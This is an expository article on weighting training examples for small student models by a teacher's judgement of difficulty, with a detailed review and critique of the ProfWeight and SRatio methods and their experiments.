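# Weighting and selecting training examples for small networks by a teacher's judgement of difficulty

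## What it means to weight training examples by a teacher's judgement

Example weighting is a machine learning technique that makes some training examples count more than others. A model usually learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, and ordinary training weights them all equally. To train a small model, called the student, researchers can get the weights from a larger, already trained model, called the teacher. The teacher gives each example a difficulty score, which determines how strongly that example influences the student.

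Engineers often want a small model even when a large one is available. In *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018) mention manufacturing specialists who trust the kind of decision tree they have used for years, companies with too little data to train a large model, and drones and sensors without the memory or power for a deep network. Small models are usually less accurate, and weighting the training examples is meant to recover some of that accuracy without enlarging the model.

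### The weighted objective

A classifier takes an input and outputs a probability for each possible class. Its loss on an example is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label, so a probability of 0.90 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.50 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 about 3.0. Weighted training looks for the student parameters θ that minimise

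$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where n is the number of examples, x and y are an example's input and label, f is the student, ℓ is the loss, and w is the sample weight, which is never negative. If every weight is one, this is ordinary training. If the weights are all either one or zero, it is selection, meaning that the student trains on some examples and never on the rest. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, treat the two as hard and soft versions of the same operation.

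Suppose a student's losses on three examples are 0.1, 0.7 and 3.0. The hardest example supplies 79% of the total loss. Now weight each loss by the teacher's confidence, the probability the teacher gives to the example's label, and suppose these weights are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The weighted losses are 0.095, 0.35 and 0.15, so the hardest example's share drops to 25%, while the middle example's rises to 59%. The easy example supplies only 16%, because its loss is too small to matter much at any weight. When student and teacher roughly agree on which examples are hard, weighting by confidence therefore gives the most influence to examples of intermediate difficulty, rather than to the easiest ones.

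The total has also shrunk, from 3.8 to 0.595, which has much the same effect on training as a lower learning rate. Dividing each weight by the average weight removes this side effect and turns 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 into 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1. A constraint of this kind is essential when an algorithm learns the weights instead of computing them from a formula, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would minimise the loss. Dhurandhar and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the average near one.

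The formula does not require a teacher. Boosting, which Freund and Schapire describe in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (1999), trains a series of simple rules and raises the weight of every example that the latest rule misclassified. Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (2010), gives weight one to examples whose current loss is below a threshold and weight zero to the others, and loosens the threshold as training goes on. Both methods measure difficulty by the learner's own errors or losses. Using a teacher adds work, since it has to be trained first. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the losses of a barely trained student are a poor guide to which examples are easy.

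### Weights and soft labels

Weighting changes how much an example counts in training, whereas distillation, the better-known way for a small model to benefit from a large one, changes the output that training aims for. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for all the classes, called soft labels or soft targets.

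Suppose the student gives a photograph labelled "horse" probabilities of 0.6 for horse, 0.3 for deer and 0.1 for dog, and the teacher gives 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. With cross-entropy, the gradient on each class's score is the student's probability minus the target, so the ordinary label produces gradients of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. A weight of 0.7 scales these to −0.28, 0.21 and 0.07, but they still reach zero only when the student gives "horse" a probability of one. Using the teacher's probabilities as a soft label instead produces gradients of −0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which reach zero when the student matches those probabilities.

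Hinton and colleagues found it best to combine ordinary labels with soft ones, with most of the emphasis on the soft ones. They also raise the "temperature", a number that divides the class scores, to flatten the probabilities and make small differences between unlikely classes visible. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained with ordinary labels alone and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67. Soft labels can carry this much information because they record, for instance, that one particular 2 looks a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7. A sample weight is a single number per example, so it can't record these similarities.

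In return, a weight works with almost any learning algorithm. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that distillation suits cross-entropy and a few other losses, whereas their weights can be used directly in a decision tree or a support-vector machine. Both approaches work poorly when the teacher is overconfident. If it gives nearly every example's label a probability close to one, the weights are nearly all close to one and have almost no effect. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) describes the same problem in distillation, where the soft labels become nearly identical to ordinary labels.

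Weights can also be applied to a distillation loss, where the exact meaning of "confidence" matters. Some methods ignore the label and use the entropy of the teacher's output, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. If a teacher gives 97% to "truck" for a photograph labelled "car", its entropy is low, so an entropy-based weight is high, but its confidence in the label is close to zero, so a label-based weight nearly removes the example. If the teacher is wrong, the entropy-based weight reinforces its mistake and the label-based weight discards a good example. *I-SDPO* (2026), which uses entropy-based weights to train language models, warns that "confidence is not correctness" and that such weights cannot correct a teacher with a confident bias.

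### Fit, generalisation and capacity

Fit is how closely the student matches its training data, measured by unweighted training loss or accuracy. The loss must be unweighted because a weighted loss can fall without any change in the student, as it did from 3.8 to 0.595 above. Generalisation is the student's performance on new data from the distribution it will face. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two, so a student with 4% errors in training and 9% on new data has a gap of five percentage points. Hinton and colleagues note that training usually optimises fit, although the user cares about generalisation.

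A model's capacity, roughly its size, is the range of functions it can represent and in practice learn. Classical theory links capacity to the gap between training error and error on new data. For boosting, Freund and Schapire show that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term of order √(Td/m), where m is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the simple rules being combined, and T is the number of rules. The possible gap therefore grows with capacity and shrinks with more data. However, the bound is loose, and they also report that boosting sometimes kept reducing test error long after training error had reached zero, the opposite of what the bound suggests.

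A small student often runs into trouble earlier, because it can't fit all its training examples. A very limited student might give the same output for ten photographs, seven of cats and three of dogs. Ordinary training would make it predict "cat" with 70% probability. Reducing the weight of each dog photograph to 0.1 would raise that to 96%. Accuracy is 70% either way, but the average unweighted loss worsens from 0.61 to 0.99. Weighting can change which errors a student of a given size makes, but it can't add capacity. It helps when giving up on some examples lets the student do better on others that matter more, which can happen in a real network because all the examples share the same parameters.

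### Why an example is hard

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong or ambiguous, because it is rare, or because it needs more capacity than the student has. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides examples into mislabelled, rare and complex ones. Other taxonomies divide them differently; *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), for example, separates outliers from atypical examples.

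A wrongly labelled example should have a weight of zero, since anything the student learns from the label is false. The teacher's low confidence in a label can reveal that it is wrong, provided that the teacher did not train on the same example. Large networks can fit wrong labels too. Maini and colleagues trained theirs to 100% accuracy on data with a tenth of the labels deliberately changed, after which the network's predictions on its own training set no longer revealed the errors. Ambiguous examples are a milder problem. If a scrawled digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, no model can get its average loss on such examples below about 0.69, however long it trains. Reducing the example's weight makes sense, but a soft label is arguably better because it can represent the even split.

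A rare example, such as an ostrich in a collection of garden birds, deserves full weight or more. Its label is correct, the student may well be able to learn it, and hardly any other example teaches the same thing. The teacher was also trained on few ostriches, so its confidence may be low, and a weight based on confidence would then be too small. How much weight the ostrich deserves depends on the data the student will be used on. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, argue that outliers with features unlikely to appear at test time are less worth learning.

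The score fails in the opposite direction when an example exceeds the student's capacity. If the teacher gives the label a probability of 98%, the weight is close to one, even though the student cannot use the example. The workshop version of the same work, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning, and not yet learned* (2021), counts a test label as noisy if the chosen type of model could not predict it even with unlimited training data. By that definition, the label of a single photograph can be noisy for the student but not for the teacher. The teacher's final output does not show this difference, so detecting it requires another signal, such as the student's own confidence or classifiers attached to the teacher's inner layers.

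Experiments by Maini and colleagues show that simple scores, such as how late a network learns an example, are poor at separating mislabelled, rare and complex examples. They trained an image network on half of a dataset and noted when it learned each example for good. They then continued training on the other half and noted when the network forgot each example from the first. In a mixture of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled examples. In another test, with subgroups of 32 to 500 images, it learned the small subgroups late. Forgetting time separated the three types much better. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, while it forgot rare ones slowly in synthetic data and retained complex ones.

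Confidence had a mixed record at finding wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels wrong, the network's confidence in each label, added up over training, ranked a random mislabelled example as harder than a random clean one 95% of the time, compared with 94% for forgetting time. On Imagenette, another image set, the figures were 79% for confidence and 93% for forgetting time. A score that detects wrong labels well can still be a poor guide to which examples to drop. Removing the slowest-learned examples from CIFAR-10 without added label noise lowered test accuracy more than removing examples at random. Removing the quickly forgotten ones lowered it less than random removal, and with noisy labels it improved accuracy. In these experiments a network scored its own training data, so they are indirect evidence about teachers and smaller students. They do show that "hard" examples include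 some of the most useful examples in the set and some of the worst.

A finer difficulty score only partly separates unclear examples from rare ones. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) replaces the single scale with two, which measure how deep in a network the prediction for an example settles when the network has trained on that example and when it has not. Among CIFAR-10's bird images, the group that is hard on both scales still contains both unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird.

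### Two opposing intuitions

One view is that a small model's capacity should go to what it can learn. Dhurandhar and colleagues want the student's training to ignore "truly hard examples" and focus on easier ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Dual-Student Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Image Classification* (2025) makes the same case for distillation, on the grounds that a teacher's confident predictions are more likely to contain patterns that generalise.

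The other school would devote the student network's capacity to examples it still gets wrong. Boosting works this way, and the idea is also used with teacher models. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026), which is about schoolchildren's mistakes in mathematics, classes an answer that the teacher model gets right with 91% confidence as having little training value.

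Favouring hard examples and favouring easy ones both have known problems. Mindermann and colleagues found in controlled tests that choosing the examples with the highest loss mostly picks out those with corrupted labels, which severely harms performance. Favouring easy examples wastes training on things the model already knows. In the workshop version of their work, they tested this with a tenth of the labels corrupted and found that steering training away from noisy examples, without any other selection, gave no better test accuracy than random choice.

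Whether to favour easy or hard examples seems to depend mostly on the data. Wang and colleagues review literature on this choice, much of it about curricula, which also vary the order of the examples. In that literature, favouring easy examples works better when there are many wrong labels or outliers, or when the task is very difficult. Favouring hard ones works better on clean data, and it can help when some classes are much rarer than others, because the rare classes tend to have higher losses. Wang and colleagues regard the choice as an open problem. One of the compromises they describe is to pick examples the model has sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which leaves out those it has mastered and those it never gets right.

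## ProfWeight: difficulty weights from probes inside the teacher

A very accurate teacher's confidence in each label is a poor weight because it is nearly always close to one. Calibrating the teacher, which means adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right, doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated teacher that is right 95% of the time is still 95% confident on average, and Dhurandhar and colleagues note that most of its scores would remain high, perhaps 90% or more.

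ProfWeight, introduced in 2018, draws its weights from the teacher's inner layers as well as its output. Inner layers classify less accurately, so their confidence varies more from one example to another. Some of the same researchers later extended the method into SRatio, which divides the teacher's confidence by the student's.

### Computing the weights

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer of a network, while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio introduced probes as a tool for studying networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly at each deeper layer. Dhurandhar and colleagues attach probes throughout the teacher and record the probability each probe gives to an example's label. They call the resulting curve, from the first layer to the last,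 a confidence profile. The curve should be high from the early layers onwards for a clearly written digit, but may rise only near the output, or never, for a badly written one.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the teacher, freeze it, and train the probes on the teacher's own training data.
2. Train the student without weights and measure its error.
3. Keep the probes whose error is at most the student's error minus a margin.
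4. For each of the student's training examples, average the confidence of these probes in the label. This average is the weight.
5. Train the student again with the weights.

In symbols, the set of probes to keep and the weight of example i are

$$I = \{u : e_u \le e_S - \alpha\}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{u \in I} P_u(x_i)[y_i]$$

where e with subscript u is the error of probe u, e with subscript S is the unweighted student's error, α is the margin, and the last term is the probability that probe u gives to the label of example i.

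Suppose three probes are accurate enough to keep. For an easy photograph, they assign its label probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which average 0.95. For a harder one, they assign 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.47, so the easy photograph counts about twice as much. With the last layer alone, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.8, and the easy photograph would count only 24% more. The average doesn't depend on the order of the layers, so a photograph with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which the teacher gets right early and wrong at the end, would also have a weight of 0.47.

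Dhurandhar and colleagues justify the third step by arguing that a teacher must be at least as good as its student. A larger margin leaves fewer and more accurate probes, and the largest useful margin leaves only the last layer. They call this special case ConfWeight, though "last-layer weighting" is a plainer name. As written, the algorithm measures all the errors on the student's training set. If the student fits that data well, its error will be close to zero, so no probe could beat it and the method would fail. In their image experiment, they compared the probes with the student's test accuracy instead.

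### Learning the weights

In a second version, a small neural network takes the confidences of the selected probes as input and outputs the weight. All the weights start at one. The algorithm then alternates between training the student with the current weights and adjusting the weighting network to reduce the student's weighted loss. To stop all the weights from falling to zero, Dhurandhar and colleagues add the penalty

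$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i - 1\right)^2$$

where m is the number of examples and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If every weight falls to 0.5, the penalty is 0.25γ, and if every weight falls to zero, it is γ. A second penalty, on the size of the weighting network's parameters, keeps them from growing without limit.

The first penalty controls only the average weight. For a given average, the easiest way to reduce the weighted loss is to shift weight from examples the student gets wrong to examples it already gets right. This version should therefore also favour easy examples, much as self-paced learning does. It can't put all the weight on a handful of them, because examples with the same probe confidences must have the same weight.

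In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) instead give weight, at each training step, to the examples whose gradients point in a similar direction to the gradient on a small, clean validation set. They thus choose weights to improve performance on held-out data rather than to reduce training loss. Their method needs clean validation data but no teacher, and it takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

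### Results on CIFAR-10

For their main experiment, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained the teacher and its probes on 30,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and the students on the other 20,000, so the teacher had not been trained on the images it scored. The teacher was a residual network, a type of deep image classifier, with 15 blocks of layers. The students had 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and were between about a fifth and two thirds of the teacher's size. The researchers used 500 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and the other 9,500 for the final test.

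The teacher reached 84.5% accuracy. The accuracy of its 18 probes ranged from 30% for the first to 84.5% for the last. The main results use the 14th probe, which reached 80%, and those above it. The table gives each student's mean test accuracy in per cent over about four runs, with standard deviations.

| Training method | 3 blocks | 5 blocks | 7 blocks | 9 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 73.15 (±0.70) | 75.78 (±0.50) | 78.76 (±0.35) | 79.90 (±0.34) |
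| Last-layer weights | 76.27 (±0.48) | 78.54 (±0.36) | 81.46 (±0.50) | 82.09 (±0.08) |
| Averaged probe weights | 76.56 (±0.62) | 79.25 (±0.36) | 81.34 (±0.49) | 82.42 (±0.36) |
| Learned probe weights | 77.52 (±0.01) | 78.24 (±0.01) | 80.16 (±0.01) | 81.65 (±0.01) |
| Distillation | 65.84 (±0.60) | 70.09 (±0.19) | 73.40 (±0.64) | 77.30 (±0.16) |

Averaged probe weights improved accuracy by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. But last-layer weights achieved about 90% of that improvement on average, and did slightly better than the averaged weights for the seven-block student. These results support weighting by the teacher's confidence much more than they support using probes. Dhurandhar and colleagues think the last layer did well because this teacher, trained on only 30,000 images, was not accurate enough for its confidences to cluster near one.

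Learning the weights helped the smallest student most and did worse than simple averaging for the other three. The deviations of 0.01 for this version are hard to believe if they are in percentage points, because the networks were trained separately and 0.01 points is only about one of the 9,500 images. The figure may be a fraction, in which case it means one percentage point.

The choice of probes also departs from the algorithm in one case. The algorithm would have excluded the 14th probe, because its accuracy of 79.6% is slightly below the unweighted nine-block student's 79.9%.

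A more serious limitation is that the weights contain information from 30,000 images that the unweighted student never had. That is realistic if somebody else trained the teacher on private data, but an engineer with all 50,000 images would want to know whether weighting beats ordinary training on the full set, which the experiment doesn't test. One conference reviewer of Dhurandhar and colleagues' paper objected that giving the student a smaller dataset was "already setting it up for failure". Another suspected that models trained on so few images overfit, and suggested repeating the experiment on a larger dataset.

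Weighting may help the student by reducing overfitting, so that it memorises fewer odd examples. The original motivation is that the student lacks the capacity for hard examples and should ignore them. But a small residual network that trains for 500 passes over 20,000 images may fit most of them and generalise poorly, in which case capacity could matter little. The published accuracies are for test images, so they don't show which explanation is right.

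### A decision tree in a chip factory

The second experiment gives much stronger support for probes. A semiconductor manufacturer wanted to predict how much metal an etching process removed from each wafer, because measuring it directly was slow and expensive. The three classes were below, within and above specification. The data covered 100,023 wafers, each with 5,104 measurements, such as gas flows, acid concentrations and pressures. The experiment used the earliest 70% of wafers for training and the latest 30% for testing.

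A neural network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units reached 91.2% accuracy, but the engineer preferred decision trees. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained trees with CART, a standard algorithm, and obtained these test accuracies:

| Training method for the tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 74.3% |
| Distillation, best of ten temperatures | 75.6% |
| Last-layer weights | 77.1% |
| Extracting a tree from the network | 77.5% |
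| Averaged probe weights | 87.3% |
| Learned probe weights | 87.4% |

Averaged probe weights closed 77% of the gap between the tree and the network, compared with 17% for last-layer weights. The researchers then showed the engineer which measurements mattered most in the improved tree, including certain pressures and the time since the last cleaning.

A gain of 13 points from weights alone is surprisingly large. At each step, CART chooses the split that best separates the classes, and it never reconsiders earlier splits. Weights can change which splits it chooses. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss (2019), in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know*, suggest that this is why weights from an accurate teacher may help simple models such as trees. Better splits are also the more plausible source of the gain because the other effect of weighting, changing the predicted class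 at the end of a branch, would usually reduce accuracy. If 55 of the 100 wafers at the end of a branch are within specification and weighting makes the tree predict "above", its accuracy on similar wafers falls from 55% to at most 45%.

Dhurandhar and colleagues attribute the last layer's poor result here, after its good result on CIFAR-10, to the network's accuracy of over 90%. Alternatively, the network may have been scoring wafers it had trained on, since they describe no separate training data for it in this experiment. A network's final confidence in its own training labels is often close to one, even for examples it would get wrong if they were new. Probes on a layer of 1,024 units can't easily memorise 70,000 wafers, so they may preserve differences between wafers that are lost in the output. If so, probes are most useful when the teacher has to score its own training data, and may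 be unnecessary when it has fresh data to score.

The evidence is limited to one private dataset, split once by time. A reviewer worried that this split might bias the result, since one of the inputs, the time since the last cleaning, itself depends on time. Testing on the latest wafers does match how a factory would use the model, and with 30,000 test wafers a gain of 13 points is not sampling noise. But the gain could still be specific to this process or this period.

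### Checking the comparison with distillation

On CIFAR-10, distillation did worse than ordinary training by 2.6 to 7.3 points. This is unusual, since distillation is meant to improve on ordinary training, as it did for Hinton and colleagues on MNIST. The way Dhurandhar and colleagues applied it probably explains much of the difference.

They appear to have trained the students on soft labels alone, whereas Hinton and colleagues found it best to include the ordinary labels too. They also chose a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the teacher's probabilities instead of softening them. With two classes, it turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. The teacher misclassified 15.5% of the students' 20,000 training images, so distillation trained the students on a sharpened wrong answer for about 3,100 of them. Weighting keeps the correct labels for these images and reduces their influence.

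The tuning was also coarse. The temperatures listed for the search jump from 0.5 to 3, omitting the commonly used values of 1 and 2. For the nine-block student, test accuracy varied between 68% and 77% across the temperatures, without a clear trend. The 500 tuning images were too few to distinguish settings with similar accuracy, because the standard error of an accuracy of 80% on 500 images is 1.8 points. Weighting therefore beat a weak version of distillation in this experiment.

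### Checking the learning rate

Averaged probe weights are below one, so some of their benefit could come from a lower effective learning rate. If they average 0.8, each training step is about 20% smaller. The teacher was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and presumably the student was too, since Dhurandhar and colleagues write that they kept the training settings the same throughout. Shrinking the loss makes the same weight decay relatively stronger, by 25% in this example. Either change might help a student that overfits. Ren and colleagues normalise the weights in every batch partly to avoid changing the effective learning rate.

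Two results suggest that the overall size of the weights does not explain all of the gain. First, the learned weights improved every student by 1.4 to 4.4 points, even though the penalty keeps their average near one. Second, CART has no learning rate, and multiplying all the weights by the same number normally leaves its splits unchanged, so the gain on the wafers must come from differences between the weights. For the averaged weights on CIFAR-10, shuffling them among the images would be a direct control.

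The experiments also don't test the opposite policy, which would train the same students with weights that rise with difficulty. One reviewer could easily imagine an argument that a simple classifier should get the hard examples, because they mark the boundary between classes more precisely.

### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. The 2019 work by Dhurandhar and colleagues includes a CIFAR-10 table, but its accuracies for ordinary training, last-layer weighting, averaged probes and distillation are identical to the 2018 ones, so it isn't a replication. *Global White Box Explainers*, part of the documentation for the model-explanation toolkit AIX360, lists an implementation of ProfWeight that others could try.

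The 2019 work contains new tests of weighting by the teacher's final confidence. The teachers were sets of 100 decision trees, and the students were single trees or linear support-vector machines. Across 24 combinations of dataset, teacher and student, weighting reduced the student's error in 13, left it unchanged in seven and increased it in four. Most changes were small. The largest reduction was 1.6 percentage points and the largest increase was 1.7, compared with gains of two to three points on CIFAR-10. Weighting by final confidence evidently does not reliably reduce error on small tabular datasets. The tests did not evaluate weights from probes, since these teachers had no layers.

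### The theorem

Dhurandhar and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for keeping the average weight at one. Let P(x|y) be the distribution of inputs in class y in the test data. They treat the unweighted student, M, as if it were the best classifier for some other distribution, with subscript M below. The ideal weight would then be the ratio

$$w(x,y) = \frac{P(x\mid y)}{P_M(x\mid y)}$$

which raises the weight of inputs that are more common in the test data than in the student's implied distribution. This is importance sampling, a standard way to correct for a mismatch between two distributions. The theorem considers candidate weights of the form P/Q, where Q is the distribution implied by some other possible student. It states that if a candidate's average under the unweighted student's distribution is one, then the candidate must be the ideal ratio.

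The method does not compute these ratios. A probe estimates how likely a label is given an input, and the theorem does not connect the average of such estimates to the ratio of two input distributions. The averaged version of ProfWeight also does not impose the condition on the average.

The theorem also fails on its own terms. If Q equals P, every weight is one, which satisfies the condition but amounts to ordinary training. There are other exceptions whenever an input can take more than two values. Take three possible inputs with test probabilities P = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and student probabilities (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The ideal weights are 2, 2/3 and 2/3. If Q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the candidate weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their average under the student's distribution is

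$$\tfrac14(1.5) + \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(0.5) = 1$$

so they satisfy the condition without being ideal. A single equation can't determine a whole distribution.

Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the best choice of weights and student reaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the test data. This holds only if the student can represent the best possible classifier, and a small student usually needs help because it can't. One reviewer found the theory unconvincing and considered the case for the method mostly empirical, which seems right.

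### Do probes measure difficulty?

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* provides independent evidence that inner layers reveal difficulty, using a measure called prediction depth. The researchers placed a nearest-neighbour probe after each of several layers. Each probe finds the 30 training examples whose activations are most similar to a new example's, and predicts their most common label. Prediction depth is the earliest layer whose probe, along with all later ones, agrees with the network's final prediction. If the probes predict "cat, dog, bird, bird, bird" and the network also predicts "bird", the prediction depth is the layer of the third probe.

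Across four image datasets, predictions that settled in earlier layers were more often correct and more consistent between separately trained networks. Networks also tended to learn these examples early in training. Prediction depth agreed across architectures too, though more closely between two convolutional networks than between one of them and a fully connected network. This agreement is encouraging for ProfWeight on CIFAR-10, where the student is a shorter version of the teacher, but less so when the student is a decision tree, for which different examples may be difficult.

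ProfWeight's weights differ from prediction depth, which is based on the network's own prediction and ignores the given label. A mislabelled photograph can therefore have a low depth if the network has not trained on it, but ProfWeight would give it a low weight.

The choice of nearest-neighbour probes also points to a weakness of linear ones. When the researchers tried logistic regression, a linear probe, it separated the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly after the first convolution. In the standard design, that layer produces 65,536 numbers per image, more than there are training images, so a linear classifier can memorise them. Such a probe would classify all its training images correctly, so its scores would not show which ones are difficult. Dhurandhar and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by scoring new images. An image teacher that had to score its own training set might gain much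 less from linear probes than the wafer network did.

A probe on an inner layer can sometimes classify an image correctly when the network's output is wrong. The researchers selected 100 images that networks found ambiguous when they hadn't trained on them, but easily matched to their class when they had. The full network classified 25% of these correctly, while a probe at the fourth layer classified 98% correctly. Averaging over layers would give such images more weight than the last layer does, which seems desirable if they are correctly labelled. But ProfWeight keeps only probes that are more accurate than the student, and those are usually near the output, so it may discard the layers that help most.

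A single teacher's scores are also noisy. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared many difficulty scores, though not probe averages, for CIFAR-10 images over 40 training runs of the same network. The scores mostly agreed on a single scale from easy to hard, but an example's position on it changed from run to run, especially for hard examples. Even with each score averaged over five runs, two such averages disagreed about whether 5% to 20% of the examples belonged in the harder half of the dataset. ProfWeight scores each example with one trained teacher, and averaging that teacher's probes can't remove errors they all share. This noise affects a smooth weight less than a cut-off, because a small change in score changes the weight only slightly.

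More recent research suggests that probes can also detect difficulty in language models. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe of a model's hidden states tracked a problem's difficulty even after accounting for its length and topic. For two of the models, the uncertainty of the first output word added almost no information beyond the probe's. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) treats difficulty as a confound in studies that use probes to predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed. Few of these studies fully control for difficulty, so their probes may simply be detecting hard problems, which is what a probe used to set weights should do. These probes differ from ProfWeight's, which learn to predict class labels and reveal difficulty only indirectly.

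### Probe outputs as soft labels

A probe's output can also replace the teacher's soft labels in distillation. Brown and Russell (2026) do this in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, using a method they call Probe-KD. Their teacher is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and their student is a text classifier with 86 million. They train one probe, a small neural network, to answer multiple-choice questions from the activations of all 28 layers of the teacher. The student then learns from the probe's probabilities together with the ordinary labels.

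The probe extracted more information than the teacher's own answers showed. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, it was right 50.3% of the time and the teacher 44.7%. It was also much better calibrated, with an average confidence of 52% against the teacher's 74.5%. On the three other tests its advantage was between 0.6 and 2.1 points.

Much less of this reached the student, as its test accuracies show:

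| Student's training | AQuA-RAT | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels only | 29.3% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| Distillation from the teacher's output | 26.6% | 50.9% | 74.4% | 24.5% |
| Distillation from the probe | 29.4% | 50.1% | 75.1% | 30.7% |

ARC contains school science questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. The probe's soft labels worked better than the teacher's on three of the four tests. Brown and Russell's method scored 2.2 points below ordinary training on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 below on MMLU, although they write that it matches or exceeds ordinary training on all four tests. The student's average score was slightly higher with ordinary labels alone. Distillation from the teacher's output also did worse than ordinary training on three tests, so the 2018 experiments are not the only ones in which distillation did poorly.

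The student may be too weak to benefit, since its results are not far above the 20% on AQuA-RAT and 25% on MMLU that guessing would score. The probe may also have memorised its training labels, since it has about 53 million parameters, trains on a few thousand questions at most, and then produces soft labels for the same questions. If so, its soft labels would be close to ordinary ones, which would explain why the student did about as well with either. Scoring examples that the probe had not trained on, as Dhurandhar and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, would avoid this problem.

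## SRatio: weighting by the ratio of the teacher's confidence to the student's

ProfWeight takes little account of how well the student already does on each example. The student's overall error helps decide which probes to keep, but two examples with the same probe confidences get the same weight even if the student classifies one perfectly and gets the other wrong. Dhurandhar and colleagues doubted that giving more weight to examples that are already very easy for the student would help it generalise. Their later method, SRatio, released in 2019 and published in final form in 2020, weights each example by the teacher's confidence divided by the student's.

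### Computing the ratio

Like ProfWeight, SRatio first trains the student without weights and keeps only the versions of the teacher (the probes, if the teacher is a neural network) that beat its error by a chosen margin. The ratio and the weight for example i are then

$$r_i = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in I} \zeta_j(x_i)}{S(x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } r_i \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{if } r_i > \beta \end{cases}$$

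where I is the set of m versions kept, ζ with subscript j is the confidence of version j in the example's label, S is the confidence of the first, unweighted student in the same label, and β is a cut-off. The student then trains again with these weights. With a cut-off of 10, four examples might come out like this:

| Teacher's average confidence | Student's confidence | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
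| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0 |

An example that is easy for both models has a weight of one, and an example that is hard only for the student has a weight of three. The example in the last row is so hard for the student that the method drops it. The logarithm of the ratio is the student's loss minus the teacher's, so SRatio is in the same family as methods that rank examples by the difference between two models' losses.

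### Which examples gain weight

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9, the weight rises from 1 to 10 as the student's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and is zero below that. The scheme therefore favours moderately difficult examples over those the student already predicts confidently and those it has almost no chance of getting right. A lower cut-off narrows this range. With a cut-off of 2, every example for which the student's confidence is below 0.45 would be dropped.

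A decision tree shows the effect of dividing by the student's confidence. Suppose an unweighted tree sends ten photographs, seven of cats and three of dogs, to the end of the same branch, where it gives "cat" a probability of 70%. If the teacher is 90% confident in all ten labels, each cat gets a weight of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and each dog gets 0.9/0.3, or 3. The cats and the dogs then each have a total weight of 9, whereas ProfWeight would have left the ratio at seven to three. Predicting "cat" for the whole group now gives the same weighted error as predicting "dog", so a split that separates the two classes becomes more useful. AdaBoost, the standard form of boosting, has a similar effect because it updates the weights so that the examples the latest rule got wrong make up half of the total.

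This helps only if the student can find a better split. If it can't, the weighted data no longer has the majority that made the student's prediction right 70% of the time.

The cut-off matters most for isolated examples. A student's confidence of 0.05 could mean that one dog shares a branch with 19 cats. With a weight of 18, the dog would count as much as all 19 cats together, even if its label were wrong. Dhurandhar and colleagues set such weights to zero because they don't want the student to depend on a few examples and expect effort spent on extremely hard ones to be wasted.

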